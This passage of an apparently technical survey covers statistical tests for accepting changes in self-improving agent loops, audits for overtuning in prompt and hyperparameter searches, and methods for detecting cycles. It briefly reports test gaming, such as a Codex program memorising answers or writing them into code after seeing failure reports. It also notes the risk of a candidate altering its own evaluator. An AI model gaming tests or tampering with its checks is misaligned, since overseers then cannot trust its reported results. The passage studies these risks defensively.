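*PACE* uses a test that remains valid however often the loop checks the result. It treats the comparison as a series of bets that the candidate will win. The imaginary bettor starts with wealth E = 1 and stakes half of the current wealth on each decisive case:

- If only the candidate is right, multiply E by 1.5.
- If only the incumbent is right, multiply E by 0.5.
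- If both are right or both are wrong, leave E unchanged.

The loop keeps the change as soon as E reaches 20. If the cases run out first, it discards the change. A candidate with no losses needs eight wins, because 1.5⁷ is 17.1 and 1.5⁸ is 25.6. One loss raises that to ten, since 0.5 × 1.5⁹ is only 19.2.

| Losses | Wins needed, one fixed-size test at 5% | Wins needed, PACE | Wins needed, fixed-size test corrected for 200 candidates |
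|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 20 |

The extra wins in the PACE column are the price of being able to stop at any time.

The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality. Let E be a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and never has an expected next value above its present value. Then, for any α between 0 and 1,

P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

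If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each decisive case with probability at most 1/2. Each bet then multiplies wealth by at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1 on average, so the inequality applies. To see why it holds, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20, which happens with probability P. No stopping rule can turn fair or unfavourable bets into an expected profit, so expected wealth is still at most 1. The runs that reach 20 alone contribute at least 20P to that expectation, so 20P ≤ 1 and P is at most 5%.

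This argument requires the win probability to stay at or below 1/2 on each new case, whatever happened on the earlier ones. Random cases that had no influence on the candidate meet this condition. Search cases that the proposer has studied may not. A program with memorised answers, like the Codex programs described earlier, would win those cases and pass the test. *PACE* reuses its search set and treats the effect of that reuse as an empirical question that the theorem does not settle. The test also can't measure qualities that the cases don't cover.

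### Experiments with PACE

The experiments in *PACE* used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In each round, another language model proposed one edit to the system prompt. The acceptance rules used 40 search cases, and a separate audit set of 120 cases measured whether each kept edit had helped. An edit counted as false if it did not raise accuracy on the audit set.

In one experiment, the agents had no substantial gain to find. They answered grade-school maths problems at temperature 0.7, so their search scores varied from run to run. The table shows averages over three seeds.

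| Model size | Changes kept, greedy | False changes, greedy | Accuracy change, greedy (points) | Changes kept, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 | 0.3 |
| 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 | 0.3 |
| 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The greedy rule kept changing the prompts without improving them, although it clearly harmed only the smallest model. The 1.5B model lost 3.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7 points between seeds. The 3B model lost nothing on average, even though the rule kept 13 changes that did not help.

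In the other main experiment, the starting prompt contained one harmful instruction, and removing it greatly improved accuracy. PACE made only that change. At 1.5B, PACE and the greedy rule both gained 57 points, but the greedy rule also kept two or three other changes per run. At 3B, PACE gained 74 points with a standard deviation of 4, while the greedy rule gained 54 with a standard deviation of 30. PACE also used 18% fewer evaluations at 1.5B because it could stop early. With a milder harmful instruction, the greedy rule gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

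The study is small, with a single author, three to five seeds per experiment, and models that were already old and weak in 2026. If two versions disagree on 10% of the 120 audit cases, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the audit would often label a true gain of one point as false. Such errors are too small to explain the difference between more than 13 changes per run and fewer than one. But a fixed-size paired test did about as well as PACE in both main experiments, so the experiments are stronger evidence for testing each change than for betting.

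### Small gains and long runs

Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false commit for each candidate separately. If a loop tests 200 useless candidates, the expected number of false commits can be as high as 200 × 0.05 = 10. If each candidate independently had the full 5% chance of being falsely committed, at least one false commit would be almost certain.

With small test sets, the actual number of false commits is much lower. If two versions disagree on eight of 40 cases, a useless candidate passes only by winning all eight, which has a probability of 1/256, so 200 attempts would produce an average of 0.8 false commits. But a candidate that wins 75% of the cases where the versions disagree would also pass only 10% of the time. PACE accepts few changes on 40 cases largely because there is so little evidence.

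More cases do not always help, because the bet is too large for small improvements. If the candidate wins a share p of decisive cases, the logarithm of wealth changes on average by

g(p) = p ln 1.5 + (1 − p) ln 0.5

per decisive case. This is zero at p = ln 2/ln 3, or about 63%. Below that, wealth tends towards zero as evidence accumulates, even if the candidate is truly better. At p = 60%, for example, g is −0.034, so after 1,000 decisive cases wealth typically falls to around e⁻³⁴. Such a candidate passes only if an early run of luck takes it to 20, and the chance of that is a little under one half, however many cases the loop can afford. If two versions disagree on 20% of all cases, a win rate of 63% corresponds to a gain of about 5 points. Many useful changes are smaller than that.

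A smaller bet fixes this. With a stake of 20%, wealth grows whenever the candidate wins more than 55% of decisive cases. At a win rate of 60%, it takes about 150 decisive cases to reach 20. But an obviously better candidate now needs 17 straight wins instead of eight.

The loop can avoid choosing a single stake by dividing its starting wealth among several. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses four equal accounts that stake 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%. Ville's inequality applies to the total because each account is a fair bet when the versions are equally good. The combined test still accepts after eight straight wins, or ten wins and a loss, and given enough cases it will also accept any candidate that wins more than about 52.5% of the decisive ones. The loop may also change the stake during the test, as long as it does so before seeing the next result. Trying several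 stakes and reporting only the most successful one would invalidate the test.

### An error budget for the whole run

A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the chance of any false commit over the entire run. Before each test k, the loop sets aside a share αₖ of a total error δ, and these shares must add up to no more than δ. The chance of at least one false commit is at most the sum of the individual chances:

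P(any false commit) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ.

One possible schedule is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)), which never totals more than δ, however long the run lasts. Every test uses up its share, even if the candidate fails. Wu and colleagues also separate screening from confirmation. The loop may search freely on development cases, but it must freeze the candidate before drawing the evidence for the final test. The candidate must not be able to change the evaluator or the record of how much of δ has been used.

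The protection requires more evidence for each successive candidate. With δ = 5% and PACE's stake of one half, the first candidate needs wealth of 40, the tenth 2,200 and the 200th 804,000, which take 10, 19 and 34 straight wins to reach. Since even the first candidate needs 10 wins, a loop with only eight decisive cases per candidate could never accept anything.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simple numerical task, in which a loop chose how finely to divide the interval when integrating functions. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. A rule that accepted any candidate that did better in a short screening test made at least one false commit in 76.5% of runs and ended with 75.8% of the functions integrated accurately enough. The whole-run budget made no false commits and ended with 77.7%, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each candidate at 5% without a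 whole-run budget also made no false commits and ended with almost the same percentage, using slightly fewer evaluations than the whole-run budget.

The two methods differed more in synthetic runs with many weak or useless candidates. With the whole-run budget, 0.15–0.20% of runs had a false commit, compared with 3.35–3.95% with separate tests. But the budget also led to lower final quality and required more evaluation in all four settings. In one setting, it accepted 5.0 useful changes per run instead of 5.4. At least 98.7% of the reduction in runs with false commits involved changes that had no effect, so the extra strictness prevented hardly any harm. The budget is not the only reason the method missed weaker gains, because these runs also used a fixed stake of 20%, which is too large for such gains.

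With enough evidence, the method can make clear decisions on a real model. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and tested two proposed continuations of its training, each on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. The first had 3,941 wins and 954 losses, and the loop kept it. The second had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but it had 401 wins and 405 losses on the new draws, so the loop discarded it. With only two decisions, the experiment can't show how often the method makes mistakes.

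Sengupta builds on this method in a larger agent system, but left the gate for harness edits out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run. He also leaves open whether the guarantees still hold when an agent's own changes alter the data it encounters.

### False commits and missed gains

A rule that rejects everything never makes a false commit, so the error rate alone can't show which rule is best. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared five rules on two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. The agents worked on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with 200 validation cases, 300 test cases, 30 rounds and five seeds per setting. The table averages the results over the six combinations of model and benchmark.

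| Rule | Final gain (points) | Kept changes that were false | Improving candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST (Gao and colleagues) | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

Almost half the changes that the greedy rule kept were not real improvements, yet it finished above PACE in four of the six settings. It kept about six times as large a share of the improving candidates as PACE did, and those gains made up for its mistakes. The average difference of 1.2 points between the two rules is about as large as its standard error, so neither has a clear advantage in final score. The greedy rule was less stable, with quality falling at some stage of the run by an average of 5 points from an earlier peak, while quality under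 PACE hardly fell at all.

The Statistical Gödel Machine performed poorly partly because of the tests that Gao and colleagues paired with it. A Hoeffding test makes very weak assumptions about the data, so it needs strong evidence. If a loop tests each change on 200 cases and divides a 5% error rate equally among 30 rounds, a Hoeffding test accepts a change only if the observed gain is at least about 25 percentage points, while an exact paired test would accept a smaller gain.

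Gao and colleagues' own rule, TRUST, controls the expected share of kept changes that are bad, rather than the chance of keeping even one. Each accepted change makes the next test a little easier, and a language model assigns more of the error budget to candidates that look promising. The formal guarantee is that, on average, at most 30% of kept changes will lower true quality by 10 points or more. This is much weaker than the measured result of 2.8%, and it depends on an assumed limit to the bias from reusing cases. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical prediction models, where a series of changes, each allowed to make the model slightly worse, could gradually erode quality. Hamm and Zhang guard against this erosion within task categories by comparing every candidate with the incumbent and with either the starting version or the best level reached so far.

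*SAGE* reports better results for strict testing. Its paired test led to a higher final score than the greedy rule in all 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models. But Wang and colleagues tuned the test's three settings on held-out data, so the results do not show how well a standard 5% threshold would have worked.

The right threshold depends on how often the proposer finds real improvements and how much harm a mistake does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, real gains were common and large, and performance under the greedy rule rose quickly at first and declined later. In PACE's experiment without a real gain, every kept change could only waste effort or do harm. It is therefore reasonable to use a loose threshold early in a run, when improvements are easy to find and a person can still undo mistakes, and a stricter one once improvements become rare. A change that goes straight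 to users or is hard to reverse needs the stricter threshold from the start.

When a strict test rejects every change, the cause may be a weak proposer or too few validation cases. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by generating more candidates from the same incumbent and evaluating them on more data. If hardly any candidates improve the system enough to matter without breaking tasks that already worked, the proposer is the problem. If many do but the normal test still rejects them, the loop needs more validation cases. A shortage of cases becomes more likely as a system approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains are smaller and take more evaluations to confirm.

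## Checking whether a hyperparameter or prompt search has overfitted

A search that chooses by validation score can end with a worse version than one it found earlier, because the worse version happened to score higher. Testing each change separately doesn't show whether this happened. An investigator can check after the run by using cases that played no part in any choice to score every version the search kept.

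### Replaying the incumbents

The audit has four steps:

1. List every incumbent from the log in order, beginning with the starting version.
2. Score each one on the same held-out cases, with the same number of attempts.
3. Subtract the final incumbent's held-out score from the best held-out score in the list.
4. Divide that loss by the largest held-out gain over the starting version.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give exact definitions. They work with errors, so lower is better. Let val(t) be the validation error of the incumbent after t configurations, and test(t) its true error on new cases:

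overtuning = test(t) − min(test(1), …, test(t))

relative overtuning = overtuning / (test(1) − min(test(1), …, test(t)))

validation-test gap = test(t) − val(t)

Suppose three successive incumbents have test errors of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.17. The overtuning is 0.17 − 0.15 = 0.02. The search had lowered the error by at most 0.05, so it later lost 0.02/0.05 = 40% of its gain, a relative overtuning of 0.4. At a relative value of 1, the final version is no better than the first. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe.

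The validation-test gap, called meta-overfitting, is easier to compute but less informative, because a search uses validation errors only to rank versions. If those errors are all too low by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. The two searches below are invented examples.

| Search | Validation errors | Test errors | Final gap | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.13 | 0.05 | 0 |
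| B | 0.19, 0.16, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Search A has the larger gap between validation and true error, but it still finishes with its best version. Search B's validation errors rank its last two versions in the wrong order. Overtuning requires some validation scores to be wrong, but wrong scores don't always cause it.

A search can have zero overtuning and still go badly. If it never replaced its starting version, its overtuning is zero, however good the candidates it rejected. Schneider and colleagues also define test regret, which compares the final incumbent with every candidate tried. If the search in the first example had rejected a candidate with a test error of 0.12, its test regret would be 0.05. Computing test regret requires a log that includes the rejected candidates. Relative overtuning can also make trivial losses look serious, because a search that lowers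 the error by 0.002 and then loses that entire gain scores 1.

Noise in the held-out scores biases the audit towards finding overtuning, because step 3 picks an incumbent partly for its luck. Suppose ten incumbents are equally good and each held-out score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3 points above the final incumbent's on average. To avoid this bias, the investigator can use half of the held-out cases to find the best earlier incumbent and the other half for a paired comparison with the final one. If the loop then returns to the earlier incumbent, the first half has been used for selection, so only the second half still gives a fair comparison.

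### How often hyperparameter searches overtune

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test results. The searches tried configurations at random or from a fixed grid. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had a relative overtuning value below 0.1. About 10% overtuned severely, meaning the search ended with a worse configuration than the one it started from. One collection, FCNet, had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs overtuned and more than 15% did so severely.

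These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved on the first configuration's test result by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. Relative overtuning is unstable or undefined for such runs. The severe cases therefore make up about 6% of all runs, plus any excluded runs that ended with a worse test result than they started with. Excluded runs could easily end worse, since a search that starts from its best configuration can only stay level or get worse. Some of the mild overtuning may also be noise, because the test errors are themselves estimates.

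To find out what affects overtuning, Schneider and colleagues looked more closely at one collection of 14,400 random searches, each of which tried 500 configurations. The collection covers every combination of four learning algorithms, three performance measures, three dataset sizes and four ways of splitting the data, on ten classification datasets with ten repeats. The table shows the coefficients of their statistical models converted into multipliers. The last two rows come from a separate comparison, which covered 250 configurations per search and one performance measure.

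| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning, where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 observations instead of 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 observations instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| 5-fold cross-validation instead of one split | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| HEBO instead of random search | × 1.09 | × 0.74 |
| SMAC3 instead of random search | × 1.21 | × 0.77 |

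If half of the searches overtune with 500 observations, multiplying the odds by 0.53 lowers that share to about 35%. Longer searches overtuned more often, but the effect levelled off later in the run.

HEBO and SMAC3 are programs for Bayesian optimization, which fits a model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next configuration. They overtuned slightly more often than random search but lost less when they did. HEBO also found configurations with lower test regret than random search did, while SMAC3 showed no clear difference.

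The learning algorithm had a larger effect than any factor in the table. The odds of overtuning were five times as high for CatBoost, which builds many decision trees, as for Elastic Net, a simple linear model. This ranking did not hold in two of the other collections, where tree-based methods were among the most robust. The statistical models also leave out interactions between factors, so each multiplier is an average over very different settings.

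### Why Kaggle competitions showed less overfitting

Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied the repeated use of public test sets in Kaggle competitions and, according to Schneider and colleagues, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The Kaggle study measured something different from the study that found severe overtuning in one run out of ten, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

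Roelofs and colleagues looked for scores that had become too optimistic through reuse, which is closer to the validation-test gap than to overtuning. A search can overtune with hardly any gap if the validation scores rank two nearly equal versions in the wrong order. The two studies' typical results also agree fairly well, since Schneider and colleagues found little or no overtuning in most runs.

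The number of cases probably explains much of the remaining difference. If a fifth of 500 observations are set aside for validation, each score depends on 100 cases. At 80% accuracy, the score's standard error is 4 percentage points. Competition test sets often contain thousands of cases, and with 5,000 the standard error is 0.6 points. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Fabris and Freitas ran an automatic tuning program on 17 datasets and found that gaps were common mainly on those with 1,000 observations or fewer.

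In another study they cite, Schröder and colleagues (2025) compared Bayesian optimization with random search on 64 datasets. Bayesian optimization had the larger gap but slightly better test results, which again shows why the gap is a poor measure of harm.

The Kaggle result is only limited reassurance about a modification loop. Competitors saw only their scores on the public test set, whereas a language model that reads a failure report can write the answers into the program, as Codex did in the Quran transcript task. Many loops also use only 40 to 200 cases, closer in size to the small datasets where overtuning was common.

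### Remedies for overtuning

Cross-validation has the most consistent evidence behind it. It divides the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been the test set. Repeating 5-fold cross-validation five times means training 25 models for each configuration instead of one. Schneider and colleagues suggest avoiding some of this computation with methods that stop evaluating a configuration once it looks poor.

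In a loop that edits prompts, cross-validating a finished prompt amounts to scoring it on all the available cases, because the prompt has nothing to train. The equivalent remedy is to use more cases, or more attempts at each case if the system's answers vary a lot.

Reshuffling gives each configuration a new random division into training and validation data. With one fixed division, the same kind of configuration can benefit from a lucky split throughout the search. Reshuffling prevents this, but it loses the advantage of comparing configurations on the same cases. Schneider and colleagues accordingly found mixed results. Across all settings, reshuffling slightly increased both the odds and the size of overtuning. But it reduced both by almost a quarter in searches that scored each configuration on a single split using ROC AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative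 ones.

In the same setting, reshuffling increased the final validation-test gap by 0.055 while lowering test regret by 0.006. The earlier formula for the best of many candidates predicts the larger gap. New splits make the candidates' errors more independent, which inflates the winner's score more, even though the winner is a better choice.

A third remedy is to choose the final configuration by its predicted score instead of its measured one. Bayesian optimization uses a model that predicts each configuration's score partly from the scores of similar ones, so a single lucky score counts for less. Lévesque (2018), whose work Schneider and colleagues summarise, tuned support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on 118 datasets. Reshuffling improved the results on new data, and choosing by predicted score could improve them further. The Bayesian searches that Schneider and colleagues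 analysed did not choose by predicted score, so their data can't be used to measure how much doing so reduces overtuning.

Lévesque also tried reserving a separate set of cases for the final choice, but this made the results worse because it left less data for the search. A modification loop with few cases has the same problem. Schneider and colleagues found that early stopping, covered in the later section on when to end a run, reduced the size of overtuning by about a quarter in the one setting where they could test it.

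### Prompts that fill up with special cases

An additional problem with prompt search is that the prompt can grow with every edit. Many methods use "textual gradients", in which one language model answers questions with the current prompt, another criticises the answers, and a third rewrites the prompt to address the criticism. *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a loop keeping every rewrite. The first edits raised accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%, but after 12 steps the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. The relative overtuning is 15.7/14.8, or 1.06, which means the later edits lost slightly more accuracy than the first edits had gained.

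Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to rules written for hard cases. For instance, to correct the model's answer to a difficult counting question, the loop might add instructions to list every object, sort the objects into categories and count only the valid ones. These instructions are unnecessary for an easy question, such as counting apples, and may confuse the model.

STEVE, their method, tests each rewrite on two groups of questions. In each round it takes four questions that the current prompt fails, along with 20 drawn at random from those the original prompt answered correctly. It accepts a candidate only if

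improvement on the failed questions − λ × loss on the solved questions > 0,

where λ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 each round. At first, fixing one of the four failures (25 points) outweighs breaking three of the 20 solved questions (1.5 × 15 = 22.5 points). By the twelfth round, λ is 2.6 and the same fix can make up for only one broken question. All candidates in a round face the same 20 questions, but the next round draws new ones, which combines paired comparison with a form of reshuffling.

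The evidence that this test helps is weaker than the example suggests. When Xu and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell by 2.1, 1.7 and 3.5 points on three benchmarks. But even without it, the final prompts were 2.8 to 14.3 points better than the originals, so a collapse like the one in the example was not the usual outcome. The test also relies on very few questions, so fixing one failure out of four could easily be luck.

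### Differences between runs and between task types

Repeating a prompt search can produce a noticeably different result. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2025) presents EGO-Prompt, which edits both a prompt and a written map of causes and effects. Zhao, Wang and Yang tested it on predicting hospital admissions, traffic crash severity and travellers' choice of transport. Performance varied by up to 20% over ten independent runs. They also report that the search sometimes overfitted its validation set and did worse on the test set.

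The design makes both problems likely. Each search makes 6 to 12 steps with two keep-or-discard decisions per step, so it can use the same 100 validation cases up to 24 times. It follows the greedy rule, and the test set also has only 100 cases. For the main results, Zhao and colleagues ran each method three times and reported the best run. The best of three normally distributed results is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a method with more variable runs gains more from reporting the best one, even if its average is no higher. Auditing one successful run would introduce the same bias, so an investigator needs to replay several complete runs, including those with poor results, to judge a prompt search.

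An average over all cases can also hide edits that help one kind of task and hurt another. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) examined logs from three prompt optimizers, five language models and 11 benchmarks. Their main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts. GPT-4o rated each prompt on 12 features, such as clarity and the amount of irrelevant information. Gong and Wen then compared the change in accuracy between edits that raised a feature's rating and edits that did not, weighting the comparison to allow for differences in the earlier prompt in each pair.

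Adding redundant or irrelevant information was associated with a 6.0-point loss on sequential tasks, such as joining the last letters of several words, but a 3.2-point gain on commonsense questions. Telling the model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with a 6.2-point gain on sequential tasks and a 1.9-point loss on commonsense questions.

Only the two results for sequential tasks remained significant after correction for the study's 60 tests. Before correction, eleven tests had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about three, so some of the other patterns may be real. But the data are observational. An optimizer may add instructions about reasoning because the previous prompt was failing, and it often changes several features at once. On the maths benchmarks, the average starting accuracy was already 97%, so scores had much more room to fall than to rise.

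Even so, a change might help on some types of task and hurt on others, which is a good reason to break down the replay results by task type. This requires enough held-out cases of each type.

### Why more questions can make prompts look alike

Using more questions reduces noise, but it can also reduce the differences in score that a search uses to choose between prompts. Suppose prompt A solves one question 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, while prompt B does the reverse. Each question separates the prompts by 40 points, but both prompts average 60% over the two questions. The prompts are equally good on that pair of questions, so the tie is not a measurement error.

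Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separate the two effects. When several prompts are each scored on K questions with M attempts per question, the expected variance of their scores is the sum of two parts:

- noise from the variation between answers, which shrinks in proportion to 1/(KM);
- real differences in the prompts' average success rates.

The second part, which comes from real differences between prompts, equals v/K + (1 − 1/K)c, where K is the number of questions, v is the average variance between prompts on a single question, and c is the average covariance between two questions. When the same prompts do well on most questions, c is positive and real differences remain however many questions the search uses. When c is zero or negative, they shrink towards zero as K grows.

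Gao, Wang and colleagues measured the real differences between prompts and the noise, using 16 prompts and 128 answers to each question. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the real differences shrank faster than the noise as the researchers added questions, so the better prompts became harder to identify. On a set of tasks with strict formatting instructions, the ratio of real differences to noise stayed about the same.

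Their method, p1, picks a few questions on which the candidate prompts differ most, after subtracting the estimated noise. They then trained a language model to write better prompts for those questions. Training on all 30 questions from AIME 2024 raised accuracy on AIME 2025 only from 47.0% with the original prompts to 47.2%. Training on just two selected questions raised it to 54.0%, and the new prompts also did better on three other sets of competition problems.

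This result depends heavily on the choice of questions and the task. Another selected pair raised accuracy to only 50.1%, and one search on a single question lowered it to 45.0% even though the training score rose. With a smaller model, the best pair gained just 1.4 points. On the formatting tasks, training on all 64 questions gave 39.5%, while training on four selected questions gave 35.7%, barely above the original 35.0%.

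The finding applies to the questions used to guide a search, not to those used to audit it. A few revealing questions may help a loop find a direction, but the large differences they produce are weak evidence of the average difference on the work users want done. The replay should use a broad held-out set, even if the differences are small.

### Converting percentages into answers

Small differences in scores are easier to judge as numbers of answers. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that manages its own prompt search. On AIME, it submitted a new prompt that it had not validated instead of the one with the best validation score. The new prompt scored 52.0% on what they call a test set of 150 examples, against 49.3% for the best-validated prompt, a difference of four answers. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's accumulated understanding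 was a more reliable guide than validation scores alone.

The two scores correspond to 78 and 74 correct answers out of 150, a difference of four. If the answers were all independent, the standard error of the difference would be 5.8 points, more than twice the observed 2.7. But the test consists of 30 problems with five attempts at each, so the answers are not independent. A single problem that one prompt solved five times and the other only once would account for the whole difference. Given this result, the new prompt could be better than the old one, equal to it or worse.

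Converting percentages to counts also helps check the lessons an agent draws from its own results. At one point, the agent added mathematical advice to the prompt. Training accuracy rose from 60% to 66.7%, but validation accuracy was 50.2%, below the original prompt's 51.1%. The agent recorded a permanent lesson that "domain-specific additions hurt validation generalization even when they help train" and began simplifying its prompts. But the training gain was only three problems out of 45, and the validation loss was only two answers out of 225. The agent's notes also list a prompt with extra rules that scored 45.8%, or 12 fewer correct answers than the original, which supports the lesson somewhat better.

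On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several documents, the agent evaluated its best prompt a second time and got a score 4.2 points lower. It then decided to trust only consistent improvements of 3 to 5 points. Yet when three additions to a prompt that had scored 68% lowered the score by 1.2, 2.0 and 2.4 points, the agent described them in its notes as harmful and concluded that the search had reached a local optimum. Because the agent had picked this prompt for its high score, later versions would tend to score lower even if they were equally good.

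## Detecting cycles of repeated states

Scores alone can't reliably reveal a cycle, so detecting one requires comparing the versions themselves. Exact repeats come first and take little computation to find. Finding versions that are only nearly the same takes more work.

### Exact returns

The search for exact returns uses the fingerprints in the log:

1. List the fingerprints of the kept versions in order.
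2. Merge consecutive identical fingerprints, because keeping the incumbent doesn't count as a return.
3. Look up whether each remaining fingerprint appeared earlier.
4. For each match, count the rounds since the last appearance.

The sequence A B B C D D E has no returns, while A B A B A has three.

When each version fully determines the next, a single repeat proves that the loop will cycle forever. If the version from round 5 reappears in round 9, then round 10 must repeat round 6, round 11 must repeat round 7, and so on, in a cycle of length 4. A cycle of length 1 is a fixed point, a version that the loop leaves unchanged.

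Few real loops meet these conditions. A proposer that samples its answers can move on from a version it has visited many times, and one that reads a history of earlier attempts receives different input on each visit. Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee that a loop meets the conditions. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times at temperature 0. Every abstract stayed unchanged in at least one round, but four changed again in the last round. In a loop with any randomness, the number of returns to a version is therefore better evidence of a cycle than a single return.

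The same search should cover discarded candidates. An incumbent may stay unchanged for 100 rounds while the proposer keeps suggesting the same few changes, which uses up evaluations without testing anything new.

Large states rarely repeat in full, so each rule in a prompt or function in a program needs its own fingerprint as well. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 450 paragraphs 50 times each. Whole paragraphs seldom repeated word for word, but individual sentences often did.

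### Versions that differ only in detail

A loop can also return to a version that works identically but looks different, because a line break has moved or a setting is written as 0.0010 instead of 0.001. To catch these returns, the log can include a second fingerprint, computed after standardising such details. This means running an automatic formatter on code and removing comments, or sorting a configuration file's entries and rounding its numbers. The exact fingerprint is still necessary because spacing and comments can affect how a language model responds to a prompt.

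A coarser fingerprint records only a program's structure. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) used one, called a "skeleton", to study how language models repeatedly change a program with no score to guide them. The skeleton keeps the program's conditions, loops and sequence of steps but replaces details such as "turn left" with the general label "action". The programs in the study controlled an agent on a grid. In each of 300 steps, a model produced a changed version, and the loop accepted every valid one.

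The table gives the average number of distinct programs and skeletons in a run. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made the changes in the first four rows, with 30 runs per instruction. The last row shows a traditional method that replaces a random part of the program with random code.

| Instruction or method | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Include exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
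| Make minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| Restructure slightly | 44 | 16 |
| Apply a small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random replacement | about 270 | 143 |

Random replacement reached about 270 programs, so a lack of possible programs does not explain why the model repeated itself. An investigator can use a similar random baseline to judge whether a loop's number of distinct versions is low. In a wider test of 50 instructions, 87% of the runs visited fewer than 20 skeletons.

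The number of distinct programs also depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced up to 301, counting the starting program, so it never repeated itself in that run. Gurkan and colleagues tested each combination of model and instruction only once, but these gaps are far larger than the differences between repeated runs with Gemini.

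Comparing skeletons can also overstate repetition. Replacing "turn left" with "turn right" may reverse what the agent does, but it leaves the skeleton unchanged. A repeated skeleton is a reason to look at the full programs, but does not by itself show that the loop is stuck.

### Distances between all versions

Detecting near-repeats requires a measure of how much two versions differ. A common one is the normalised edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. It runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common.

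Comparing each version only with the one before it will miss a cycle. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (Peitek, Hess and Apel, 2026) illustrates this with a change that the next round reverses. Versions 0 and 1 differ, and versions 1 and 2 differ by the same amount, so the loop appears to be making steady changes. Only comparing versions 0 and 2 reveals that they are identical.

The remedy is to compute the distance between every pair of versions and display the results as a grid, with rounds along both axes and darker squares for smaller distances. For 700 versions this takes 244,650 comparisons, and comparing whole lines instead of characters makes them faster. Gurkan and colleagues describe the main patterns:

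- Alternating light and dark squares mean that the loop is switching between two versions or two groups of similar versions.
- A solid dark block along the diagonal means that the loop stayed near one version for a while.
- A light rectangle between two dark blocks means that it jumped from one group of versions to another.

Their runs often combined these patterns, staying near one program for dozens of steps before jumping to another and getting stuck there. Counting distinct versions would not reveal this behavior.

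### Similarity at different lags

A grid can be hard to read, and people easily see patterns in noise. For a numerical test, let Dₖ be the average distance between versions that are k rounds apart. For versions S₁ to Sₙ,

Dₖ = [d(S₁, S₁₊ₖ) + d(S₂, S₂₊ₖ) + … + d(Sₙ₋ₖ, Sₙ)] / (n − k).

The values below are for four invented loops.

| Behaviour | D₁ | D₂ | D₃ | 1 − D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has stopped changing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
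| Alternates between two unrelated versions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotates among three unrelated versions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrites a different 10% each round | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A cycle of length k makes Dₖ lower than Dₖ₋₁ and Dₖ₊₁. High similarity at lag 2 is not enough to identify a cycle of length 2, because loops that have stopped or that change slowly also have it.

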